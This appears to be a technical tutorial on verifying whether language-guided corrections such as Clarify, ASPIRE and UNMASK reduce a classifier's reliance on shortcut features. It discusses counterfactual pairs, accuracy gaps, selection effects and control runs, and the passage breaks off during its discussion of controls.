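# How to verify that a language-guided correction removed a shortcut

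## What a language-guided correction does, and what else can raise accuracy

An image classifier learns to label pictures from examples that people have already labelled. A shortcut is an incidental feature that predicts the label in this training data but not where the model will be used. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well in training, but it will fail when the feature no longer accompanies the label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) mentions medical models that depended on hospital identifiers and image classifiers that depended on photographers' tags. The core feature is the one that determines the label, such as the shape of a bird.

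A language-guided correction is one way to repair a model that relies on a shortcut. A person or another program describes in a few words what the model gets wrong. The description is used to choose which training examples to give more weight, edit or add, and the model is then retrained. The named feature is the shortcut that the description identifies. Accuracy on the hard cases often rises afterwards, but several things unrelated to the named feature can also raise it.

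### A bird classifier and its four groups

The standard example is Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses the benchmark as one of five test beds.

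A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the named feature. Waterbirds has four, and their sizes in the training set are very uneven:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The paper's table swaps the bird and background names, but Sagawa and colleagues' description of how the dataset was built shows which count belongs to which group.

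A rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%) correctly but get every image in the two small groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3% on test images but scored 60.0% on its worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, so a group with 1.2% of the training images, the share of waterbirds on land, can lose 40 points and lower the average by less than half a point.

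The background rule would score zero on this group, so a network that scores 60% must have used the bird as well. Reliance on a feature, meaning how much the prediction changes when only that feature changes, is a matter of degree. The network also labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It may have memorised some of those 56 without learning much that carried over to new ones, which would also lower its test score. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore come from reliance on the background or from other faults.

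### Why ordinary training permits the shortcut

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f$ the model's output and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The formula contains images and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two reasons why models often rely on the shortcut. The shortcut may be easier to learn, or the core feature may be noisier in the training data, which makes the shortcut the better predictor on that data.

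The survey's definition also depends on the task. It starts from the input features that are relevant to the intended task and counts any correlation between the label and another feature as spurious, however strong the correlation is. For a model meant to recognise habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction, so whether a water background is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for.

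### Correction by reweighting

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) takes its description from a user, who doesn't need to know any machine learning. It starts with a classifier already trained with ERM. The user looks at held-out images of one class, split into those the model got right and those it got wrong, and types a short phrase for what the misclassified images contain. If the class is landbirds and the mistakes are mostly landbirds on lakes, the phrase might be "water background".

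The system then has to turn the phrase into a division of the training set. For this it uses CLIP, a model that maps both images and texts to vectors in one shared space and whose training pushed matching pairs together. The score of an image $I$ against a phrase $T$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $e_i$ and $e_t$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(I,T) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

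A threshold τ on this score separates images that match the phrase from images that do not. The user can set τ by eye, or the system can try the possible thresholds on the held-out images and keep the one that best separates the model's errors from its correct answers. The accuracy of this separation, with errors and correct answers weighted equally, gives the phrase an "error score" of 2 × (accuracy − 0.5). The score is 0 for a useless phrase and 1 for a perfect one. If a user offers several phrases for a class, the system retrains with the one that scores highest.

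The result is a triple: a class $c$, a phrase $T$ and a threshold $\tau$. It splits the training images of class $c$ into $D_{>}$, whose similarity to the phrase exceeds τ, and $D_{\le}$, the rest. Retraining then minimizes the larger of the two average losses:

$$\min_\theta \; \max\big(\mathcal{L}(f_\theta, D_{>}),\; \mathcal{L}(f_\theta, D_{\le})\big)$$

An example with invented losses shows why this can stop a model from relying on the background. Suppose CLIP splits the landbirds perfectly into 184 on water and 3,498 on land. Model A relies on the background and has an average loss of 3.0 on the first set and 0.1 on the second. Model B relies on the bird's shape, which is harder to learn, and has a loss of 0.3 on both. The average loss over all landbirds is about 0.245 for A and 0.3 for B, so ERM would favor A. The new objective favors B because the larger of its two losses is 0.3, compared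 with 3.0 for A.

Sagawa and colleagues had already used an objective of this form, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the largest average loss of any group. Group DRO needs a group label on every training image. Clarify replaces those labels with one phrase and CLIP's estimate of which images fit it. Clarify's objective, as printed, covers only the two halves of class $c$. Images of the other class have to stay in training too, since otherwise a model that always answered "landbird" would satisfy the objective. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues either weighted the two halves equally or trained only on whichever half currently had the higher loss.

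Lee and colleagues retrain only the last layer of the network, a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features. The features still encode whatever they did about water, and the correction can change only how the last layer uses it. The automatic threshold is fitted to the model's errors, so the split tends to isolate hard images even when the phrase describes them badly. In their study of 26 non-expert users, worst-group accuracy rose on average. But the phrase that gave the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was "red" for one participant and "beak" for another, and neither names a background. Those two people may simply have tried nothing better, though their results are a reason to ask how much of the gain depends on what the phrase means.

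### Correction by adding or editing examples

The second kind of correction changes the data instead of the loss. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) automates the whole process, including the description. It samples training images that an ERM classifier labels correctly, assuming that most of them contain the shortcut. A captioning model describes each image in a sentence. A large language model then extracts the objects and background mentioned in the caption, except for the labeled object, and proposes a contrasting background. Given the label "dog sled" and a caption about a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow, it extracts the man, the dogs and the snow, and proposes a desert.

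The method then tests the ERM classifier on edited pictures. Image-editing models remove one object at a time and fill in the hole, or replace the background with the proposed one. If the classifier now gets the label wrong, the method records that object or background as a probable shortcut and keeps the edited picture. It merges near-synonyms and keeps the three most frequent phrases for each class. For the bird classifier, these would probably include a lake or an ocean.

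Ghosh and colleagues then use the edited pictures for those phrases to adapt an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to the dataset, tuning only the representation of a single word. The adapted generator produces new images of each class without the shortcut, and they retrain the classifier on the old and new images together. They adapt the generator rather than simply prompting it because it has shortcuts of its own. When prompted for a dog sled, Stable Diffusion usually draws dogs too, often even when the prompt excludes them.

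Adding images directly weakens the correlation between background and label, but it also changes the size and class balance of the training set. The Waterbirds training set would need 1,001 more images to have as many waterbirds on land as on water, which would make it 21% larger and raise its share of waterbirds from 23% to 36%. Any of these changes could raise accuracy in the worst group. Ghosh and colleagues compared their images with generated images that do not target the shortcut, which is the right kind of comparison.

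### Other reasons for a gain

When worst-group accuracy goes up after a correction of either kind, at least six other explanations are available.

- The model trained on more examples. Ghosh and colleagues themselves start from the premise that more data can improve generalization, and a generator supplies more data whatever phrase steers it.
- The classes came closer to balance. A procedure that adds or upweights waterbirds makes the model readier to answer "waterbird", which helps with waterbirds on land even if the background matters as much as before. Idrissi and colleagues balanced classes without using any group labels in training, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments marked toxic or not, worst-group accuracy went from 61.3% to 67.5%.
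- Regularization was stronger, or training stopped earlier. With the groups unchanged, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model went from 76.9% to 84.6% in the worst group under a much heavier penalty on large weights, and to 86.0% when they stopped after a single pass through the data.
- Training put more weight on hard examples, whatever those had in common. *Just Train Twice* (2021) does this with no description at all: it trains a first model, finds the training examples that model gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second round.
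- Somebody tuned the model on extra labelled data. The Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, splits each kind of bird equally between land and water, and choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on it brings in group labels that the training never had. Without such labels, Idrissi and colleagues found, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points on average over four benchmarks.
- The retraining run was lucky. Over five runs of group DRO on Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues saw a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives 46.4 ± 6.9 for ERM on a version of the benchmark in which background and label always agree.

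Most of these numbers date from 2019 to 2021, but the tuning problem remains. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that every method it compares uses group labels to pick the final model, including methods that train without them. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), replacing group labels on one dataset with automatically discovered ones made selection by validation score about as good as picking a model at random.

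Together these factors can move the uncorrected baseline further than most corrections move the model. All the results below are for plain ERM on Waterbirds, with the same network architecture (a pretrained ResNet-50) and no description of any failure:

| Trained by | Settings | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard, 300 passes through the data | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Much heavier penalty on large weights | 21.3% |
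| Sagawa and colleagues | One pass through the data | 6.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Best of a search over penalty and stopping point | 63.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Best of 50 random settings, including learning rate and batch size | 85.5% |

A corrected model that reached 80% would be 20 points better than the first row and more than five points worse than the last. Heavy regularization and early stopping helped group DRO but badly hurt ERM, so using the same settings for both is not automatically a fair comparison either. The low ERM baseline still appears in recent work, with *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* listing it at 64.9%.

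### The two hypotheses

Suppose someone has described the failure, retrained the bird classifier and seen worst-group accuracy rise. The gain may come from the new model relying less on the water. It may instead be generic robustness, an improvement that more data, balancing, regularization or tuning would have produced without the description. In that case, the model may still rely on the water as much as before.

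An accuracy gain can come partly from the description and partly from the retraining itself. If worst-group accuracy goes from 60% to 80%, and the same retraining without the description would have reached 72%, then twelve of the twenty points come from the retraining and at most eight from the description. Reliance on the shortcut can fall substantially without reaching zero, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to the description. In a small simulated example, Idrissi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that relied mainly on the spurious feature. They then discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, and the retrained classifier used the core feature. This required group labels but no description. Showing that reliance on the named feature fell therefore takes different evidence from showing that the description caused the fall.

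## Stating the claim and measuring reliance before the correction

"The model uses the background" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the feature, how to change it, and what to measure in the model's output. The first measurement has to come from the ERM model, before anyone retrains it. If that model barely relies on the background, a correction has little to remove, and any gain in accuracy must come from something else.

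### Reliance on counterfactual pairs

The most direct measurement uses counterfactual pairs. A counterfactual pair is an example together with a copy that changes the named feature but not the correct label, such as a duck on a lake and the same duck in front of a forest. Suppose there are n pairs. Write $x_j$ for the original in pair $j$, $x_j'$ for the edited copy, and $y_k$ for the label that the named feature favors, which is "waterbird" when the feature is water. The mean probability shift is

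$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\,p_\theta(y_k \mid x_j') - p_\theta(y_k \mid x_j)\,\Big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's predicted probability. If removing the water makes the model less confident that it has a waterbird, the shift is negative. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the predicted label $\hat y$ changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_j') \neq \hat y(x_j)\big]$$

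The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The mean shift and the flip rate can disagree. Suppose removing the water from images of two ducks lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.97 to 0.60 for the first and from 0.55 to 0.45 for the second. The model relies far more on the water for the first duck, but only the second changes label. The mean shift is −23.5 points and the flip rate is 50%. The mean shift captures reliance even when the label doesn't change, but increases and decreases can cancel out. The flip rate avoids this cancellation, but it also counts flips that have nothing to do with the feature.

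Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, measured flip rates with a method they call SPIRE. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with each object outlined by hand. In photographs that contained both a tennis racket and a person, they covered the person with a grey box without covering the racket. The model's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time.

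A model might change its answer because of the grey box itself, which is unusual in a photograph. Plumb and colleagues checked this by hiding objects of every kind. Predictions changed in 10.0% of cases on average (median 7.7%), so the box alone is unlikely to explain 63%. But the average doesn't account for size, and people in tennis photographs are probably larger than most of the hidden objects. A tighter comparison would use a placebo edit, which is the same kind and size as the test edit but leaves the named feature unchanged.

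Heat maps of the pixels that most affect a prediction are a common alternative, and they can mislead. Plumb and colleagues show a photograph of a person and a racket whose heat map suggests that the person didn't matter to the racket prediction. But when they hid the person, the model missed the racket, and when they hid only the racket, it still predicted one.

### Accuracy gaps on unedited images

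The other way to measure reliance needs no editing. It compares accuracy on images with and without the feature, separately for each label. Writing A for accuracy on a group, Plumb and colleagues define two gaps:

$$\text{recall gap} = A(\text{racket, person}) - A(\text{racket, no person})$$

$$\text{hallucination gap} = A(\text{no racket, no person}) - A(\text{no racket, person})$$

For the bird classifier, "waterbird" replaces "racket" and "water" replaces "person". The racket model detected 86.6% of rackets in images with people and 41.2% in images without, a recall gap of 45.4 points. Its hallucination gap was only 0.5 points because it rarely reported a racket that wasn't there, but all of its false reports were on images with people. Accuracy on images with a person and no racket was 99.5%, yet this group produced roughly 40% of the model's errors because it is so large.

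The usual test set barely shows the recall gap because people appear in 99% of COCO's racket photographs. The model finds about 86% of rackets overall, but it would find about 64% if half of those photographs had no person. Plumb and colleagues therefore judge models on a "balanced distribution", in which the feature appears in half the images of each label and so gives no information about the label. They compute accuracy on this distribution by reweighting the accuracy of each group. They used only unedited photographs, since a model retrained on edited images might score well by recognising traces of the editing.

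Accuracy gaps can reflect differences between images other than the shortcut. In photographs of rackets without people, the racket may also be smaller or half hidden in a bag, so a model that ignored people altogether could still do worse on them. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem by holding the rest of the image fixed, but editing introduces artifacts that are absent from the natural images used to measure accuracy gaps. For the tennis racket, the two measurements agree, which is much stronger evidence than either would be alone.

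Both can also detect a feature that counts against a label. Ties and cats rarely appear together in COCO, and the network learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. Hiding the cat should raise the probability of "tie", and the recall gap should be negative. The statement of the claim should therefore include the expected sign.

### Why correlation in the data does not show use

A strong correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it, so these measurements are needed even for data as lopsided as Waterbirds, where 95% of waterbirds appear on water. Plumb and colleagues tested this with 13 pairs of objects in COCO. For each pair, they built training sets of 2,000 images in which the second object accompanied the first anywhere from almost never to almost always. For five of the 13 pairs, accuracy on the balanced distribution fell little or not at all as the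 correlation became nearly perfect, so those models made little use of the shortcut.

A model can also rely on a feature that doesn't help predict the label in the full dataset. People appear in 54% of all images and in 54% of images with a toothbrush, so knowing that a person is present doesn't help predict whether there is a toothbrush. Yet the toothbrush prediction changed at least 40% of the time when the person was hidden. A table of group sizes can suggest which features to test, but it can't replace testing them.

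### How UNMASK separates correlation from use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) addresses the same problem for text. Its main task is natural language inference, in which the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Models trained on such data often learn surface shortcuts, such as answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not".

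GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns. For each pattern, it wrote a line of code that returns true or false for any example. Ravuru and Srivastava repaired faulty code, merged duplicates and kept patterns whose association with a label held on two separate parts of a 5,000-example sample. This cut 625 candidates to ten. These steps examine the data and involve no trained classifier.

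The first test of the classifier is a screening test. Take the pattern "negation in the hypothesis", which goes with "contradiction". The informative examples are those that contain a negation but whose correct label is something else, because there the pattern and the truth disagree. Writing $b(x)=1$ when the pattern is present, the test computes

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = y_k \mid b(x)=1,\; y \neq y_k)$$

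and compares it with the rate at which the model predicts $y_k$ when the pattern is absent. A pattern passes if the first rate is higher at a significance level of 0.01. All ten patterns passed on both of the models tested, BERT and its more heavily pretrained successor RoBERTa.

Passing means little by itself. Like the accuracy gaps, the screening test compares different natural examples, and something else that accompanies negation could cause the extra "contradiction" answers. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore go on to edit the text:

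1. GPT-4o makes a minimal edit to an example so that the pattern disappears and the relation between the two sentences stays the same.
2. The pattern's own code checks that the pattern has gone.
3. A different model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still holds.
4. If either check fails, GPT-4o receives the reason and the history of its attempts and tries again, within a fixed limit.
5. The classifier scores the original and the accepted edit, and the difference in the probability of $y_k$ enters the mean shift.

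The paper's printed formula has the edited text in both terms, so it would always give zero. The surrounding description makes clear that the second term should be the original text, as in the formula given earlier. A pattern counts as used if the mean shift is below −3 points and a paired t-test is significant at 0.01.

Nine of the ten patterns met this standard on BERT, and six did on RoBERTa. Four of them show the range. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present than when it is absent.

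| Pattern and its label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean shift on BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words (entailment) | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Used | Used |
| Negation in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Used | Used |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | Used | Not confirmed |
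| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis (contradiction) | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The third pattern is a reason to test each model separately. RoBERTa was trained on the same data as BERT and tested on the same edits, but its probabilities hardly changed. A written description of BERT's failures could therefore name a feature that RoBERTa doesn't use, and RoBERTa wouldn't need a correction based on that description.

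The result in the last row supports only "not confirmed", because the test had just 27 pairs. The feature has the strongest correlation in the table and failed the test on both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava read as a sign that the models don't use it. But its shift on BERT, −7.4 points, is about as large as the one for negation, which was tested on 421 pairs. By their own calculation, the test with 27 pairs had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

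Sentiment data served as a check on the method. On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the statistical stage found words such as "excellent" and "terrible" that strongly predict the label. The editing stage confirmed none of the five patterns it could test on SST-2 and none of the eight on IMDB, with mean shifts of −0.26 and −0.67 points. This is the right result because such words express the sentiment that the task asks about. It does not show that the model ignores sentiment words, since an edit that removes "terrible" has to keep the review negative, so other words carry the same opinion and the model's answer stays the same. The check covers one model and one training run.

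All of this depends on the edits keeping the true label. Ravuru and Srivastava had one person audit 100 accepted edits, and 94 kept their label: 49 of 50 in the CivilComments set of online comments, and 45 of 50 in the inference data. The failures were mild, such as "never" becoming "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. But if 10% of edits changed the true label and an accurate model dropped 80 points on each, the mean shift would be −8 points, as large as several of the reported effects, without any reliance on the pattern. RoBERTa's near-zero response to the third pattern shows that label changes can't have produced much of the shift there, but for the patterns on which both models moved, part of the shift could be a correct response to changed labels.

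The design could also inflate the shifts, because the originals came from the training data and a model may be more confident about text it has trained on than about any edited version. Placebo edits, or originals the model has never trained on, would show how much this matters. The edits often remove several patterns at once, so a shift is an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. When they removed one pattern at a time from the online comments, nine of ten passed on BERT instead of all ten.

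A feature can produce a large shift without being a shortcut. The largest shift in the online comments, −66.8 points on BERT, was for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. Someone who knows the task still has to judge whether a feature is a shortcut.

### Checking which images the phrase selects

A language-guided correction uses a phrase to identify the feature before retraining. The claim "the correction reduced reliance on water" therefore assumes that "water background" picked out images with water. In *Clarify*, CLIP selects the images, and the interface lets the user check the selection by showing the validation images that match the phrase on one side and the rest on the other. Lee and colleagues distinguish between phrases that describe the errors correctly but that CLIP matches to the wrong images, and phrases that don't separate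 errors from correct answers. In the first case, the user can try other wording, such as "crimson" or "red square" in place of "red".

A phrase can have a good error score and still select blurry birds, so the score cannot replace this check. Looking at the images is better, and counting how many show water is better still. One can draw a random sample from each side of the threshold, label by hand whether each image shows water, and compute the precision (the share of selected images that show water) and the recall (the share of water images that the phrase selected). The sample should include some images close to the threshold, where mistakes are most likely. Plumb and colleagues did a similar check for colored stickers in photographs of skin lesions, where they had no outlines of the stickers. Their automatic detector found 86.7% of the stickers, and 99.0% of what it marked as stickers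 were stickers. Such figures help a reader judge how much detection errors could affect a result about stickers.

Code needs the same inspection, even though it gives the same answer every time. One of UNMASK's sentiment patterns is described as "favorite" in a negative context. Its code looks for the word "favorite" and for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so a review containing "favorite" and "know" would match. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model review and repair each line of code, but it didn't fix this error.

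It also helps to count the selected images. Lee and colleagues compared their own phrases with those from Bias-to-Text, a method that finds candidate phrases automatically from image captions. Its top phrase for the class "spotlight" was "street lamp", which matched a single image. The model got that image wrong, so accuracy on the slice was 0%, but one image is almost no evidence about the effect of street lamps.

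### Predictions written down before retraining

Once the baseline is measured, researchers should write down what each explanation of a future gain predicts before anyone sees the retrained model, because afterwards it is too easy to find an explanation that fits. If the correction makes the bird classifier rely less on the water, accuracy should fall where the water used to help and rise where it used to hurt. A generic improvement should raise accuracy in every group. If the model has only become more likely to answer "waterbird", accuracy should rise on both kinds of waterbird picture and fall on both kinds of landbird picture.

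| | Less reliance on water | Generic improvement | Readier to answer "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Waterbirds on land | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Landbirds on land | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Landbirds on water | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Mean shift when the water changes | Moves toward zero | About the same | May move either way |

Accuracy on waterbirds on land, usually the worst group, rises in every column. Worst-group accuracy, which most reports lead with, is therefore the least useful measure for distinguishing the explanations. Accuracy on the two large groups is more informative.

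The signature appears in practice, but seldom in pure form. After Plumb and colleagues corrected the racket detector, accuracy fell on rackets with people and rose on rackets without, as predicted. On images without rackets, accuracy rose both with people and without, because the corrected model was also better in general there. A classifier that distinguished runways from streets gave stronger evidence. Before correction, hiding the airplanes changed its prediction on 50.7% of runway images. Correction lowered its average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) from 95.0 to 92.8 on the original distribution and raised it from 48.9 to 83.2 on the balanced one. General improvement doesn't easily explain a small loss where airplanes helped and a large gain where they didn't.

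Smaller gaps alone are weaker evidence of less reliance because a method could close both gaps completely by making the model worse on its best groups, as Plumb and colleagues point out. Something close to this happened in their skin-lesion experiment. Feature splitting, an older correction method used for comparison, shrank the hallucination gap by 61%, while average precision on the original distribution fell from 78.3 to 70.7. The prediction for less reliance therefore has to include both smaller gaps and gains in the groups that the shortcut hurt.

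Reliance can also fall for reasons other than the description, so even a result that fits the first column needs matched controls before anyone credits the description.

A written prediction also needs to give the sizes of the expected effects, so that each part of it can turn out false. For the bird classifier it might read, with invented numbers: "On held-out pairs, replacing water with land lowers the ERM model's probability of 'waterbird' by 30 points on average. After correction the drop will be 15 points or less. Accuracy will rise on both small groups by at least five points and will not rise on either large group."

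### Why a slice chosen for its errors improves anyway

Descriptions usually come from looking at a model's mistakes, which can make a correction look more effective than it is. Some of those mistakes are on images that any such model would get wrong, and others are narrow misses. Another model will get some of the narrow misses right even without any correction.

Suppose a class has 50 validation images. Every ERM run gets the 22 easy images right, the 12 hard ones wrong, and about half of the 16 borderline ones right. The first run therefore scores 30 out of 50. Someone looks at its 20 errors and finds a phrase that selects ten of them (six hard images and four borderline ones) along with two easy images. The first run scores 2 out of 12 on this slice, or 17%. A second ERM run, trained on the same data without the description, will get about two of the four borderline images right and score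 about 4 out of 12, or 33%. Accuracy on the whole class stays about the same, because the second run gets about two fewer borderline images right outside the slice.

Reusing the images that suggested the phrase as the test of the correction therefore builds in a gain. The remedy is to divide the labelled data by purpose:

- A discovery set, on which people look at errors, write the phrase and fit the similarity threshold.
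- A tuning set for choosing regularization, stopping points and the strength of the correction.
- A test set that plays no part in either, where the phrase and threshold are already fixed.

The comparison also needs a second ERM model, trained from a new random initialization and scored on the same test set. The first ERM model is a biased baseline on any image used to choose the slice, because the slice was chosen based on that model's mistakes. This bias disappears on test images that weren't used to choose the slice, and the second model then shows how much results vary between runs.

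Choosing among phrases by the outcome creates the same problem at another stage. In *Clarify*'s user study, the average worst-group accuracy of 69.8% on Waterbirds counts only each participant's best phrase, the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Lee and colleagues' own ERM model scored 63.4%. Part of the 6.4-point difference comes from taking the best of several attempts, which was not done for the ERM model.

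### *Clarify*'s ImageNet study

Lee and colleagues applied *Clarify* to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found 31 slices of images on which a standard classifier did badly. In one slice, the classifier missed every sliding door on a car, although it recognised sliding doors inside buildings. After retraining, average accuracy on the 31 slices rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2%.

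Lee and colleagues describe in their appendix how they arrived at the slices. They set aside classes with very high or very low accuracy, for example above 80% or below 20%, so that each remaining class had enough errors and enough correct answers to compare. Software captioned the remaining images and proposed up to 50 keywords per class. The researchers kept the 100 classes whose best keyword had the highest error score, then looked at the images and wrote their own phrases. As in the user study, they then used the error score to choose the phrase for each class and could also use it to set the threshold. They did all of this on the ImageNet validation images and measured the gain from 21.1% to 28.7% on the same images.

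Errors on those images thus guided the choice of class, phrase and, where it was set automatically, threshold, and each choice pushes the starting figure of 21.1% down. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so a slice may hold a few dozen at most, and a few borderline images can change its accuracy by many percentage points.

The invented example above does not carry over exactly, because *Clarify* retrains only the last layer, and repeated ERM runs of a single linear layer would probably give nearly the same result. Selection can still exaggerate the improvement from reweighting. Any change to the training weights moves the boundary between classes a little, and an image that the first model got wrong can only stay wrong or become right. In a slice made mostly of such images, almost any change looks like progress. The study includes no retraining with irrelevant phrases for comparison,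 so it is unknown how much of the 7.6 points comes from this effect.

A 0.2% drop in overall accuracy on 50,000 validation images means that the retrained classifier gets about 100 more images wrong than the original did. The model may have given up a shortcut that used to help on the easy images of the 31 classes, or it may have become readier to answer "sliding door" and now give that answer for pictures of other things. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but accuracy by group would.

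Several of the phrases don't name shortcuts. The phrase for the dog breed briard was "shaggy dog", which describes any briard, and the phrase for "cup" was "tea cup", a kind of cup. Lee and colleagues took the lower accuracy on each slice as a sign that the classifier relied on the feature, but they ran no counterfactual edits on these slices to measure that reliance. A low score on tea cups could also mean that few of the training images labelled "cup" show tea cups, or that the model confuses them with another class.

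Most of the phrases also picked out something difficult on new images. Lee and colleagues scored the uncorrected classifier on ImageNet-V2, a separate test set with a somewhat different distribution that played no part in writing the phrases. Accuracy was again lower on the hard side of the split for 25 of the 31 classes. They also repeated the retraining with Bias-to-Text's top phrases, and accuracy on those slices went from 45.2% to 44.3%, so the reweighting procedure does not raise accuracy on every slice it is applied to. But those slices started much higher, which leaves fewer narrow misses to recover, so the comparison can't rule out selection as part of the difference.

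Lee and colleagues give ImageNet-V2 results only for the uncorrected model. With phrases and thresholds fixed beforehand, they could also have compared the retrained classifier with a fresh ERM run on 31 ImageNet-V2 slices that nobody had chosen for their errors on those images. That comparison would have been free of the selection effect.

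## Controls for corrections that reweight the training data

To measure how much of a gain depends on the phrase, researchers need extra training runs that keep the side effects of retraining but drop the phrase or its meaning.

| Run | How it is set up | Explanation of the gain that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, retrained in-house | Same code and images as the correction, ordinary average loss | Different code or settings, or a lucky seed |
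| Class balancing alone | Each class gets equal weight, with no split inside a class | The model became readier to give the rarer label |
| Random groups | Each class splits at random into groups of the same sizes as the phrase's groups | The weighting scheme helps whatever the groups contain |
| Error-based groups | Extra weight on images that the ERM model got wrong | Hard examples got more weight, whatever they had in common |
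| Shuffled description | Each class gets a phrase written for another class | Any real phrase would do |
| Irrelevant description | A fluent phrase about something unrelated to the failure | Any consistent visual split would do |
| True group labels | Groups come from the real labels for the named feature | None; it shows how much there was to gain |

### Equal tuning and regularization

ERM has to be retrained in-house because published baselines come from different code and settings. Each method then needs the same tuning budget, meaning the same range of settings, number of trials and rule for choosing the best one. The chosen settings can differ between methods, since the heavy penalty that helped Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model badly hurt their ERM model.

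Even the type of penalty can matter. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which freezes a network trained with ERM and refits only the final linear layer on a small set where all groups are equally common. The original method uses an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried it with BERT on MNLI, a language inference dataset, it scored 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% with three random seeds, against 84.6% for ERM. With an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without zeroing them, the score was only 3.4 points below ERM. A researcher who ran the correction with L2 and a control with L1 could have credited the description with some 13 points that came from the penalty. The problem doesn't affect every model, since RoBERTa scored about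 87.4% under L1 with every seed.

The control also needs to use the same model-selection rule as the correction. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the group-robustness methods they review all tune on validation sets with many minority examples, and tuning becomes unreliable where such examples are scarce.

### Random groups and placebo phrases

Suppose a phrase such as "forest background" splits the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set perfectly into 56 on land and 1,057 on water, and the correction gives each part half of the class's weight. The land images then carry 50% of that weight instead of 5%. A random split into 56 and 1,057 images uses the same set of weights but leaves the land images with about 5% on average. Both runs also reduce the effective number of examples, which for weights $w_i$ is

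$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it falls from 1,113 to about 213 in both runs, so the random run has the same side effects as the real one. If the random run also has the same gain, the content of the groups didn't matter.

A control with random groups can also reveal the effect of a change in class weight that ordinary class balancing misses. If a method splits one class in half, leaves the other whole, and weights the three groups equally, the split class gets two thirds of the total weight. Ordinary class balancing gives it one half.

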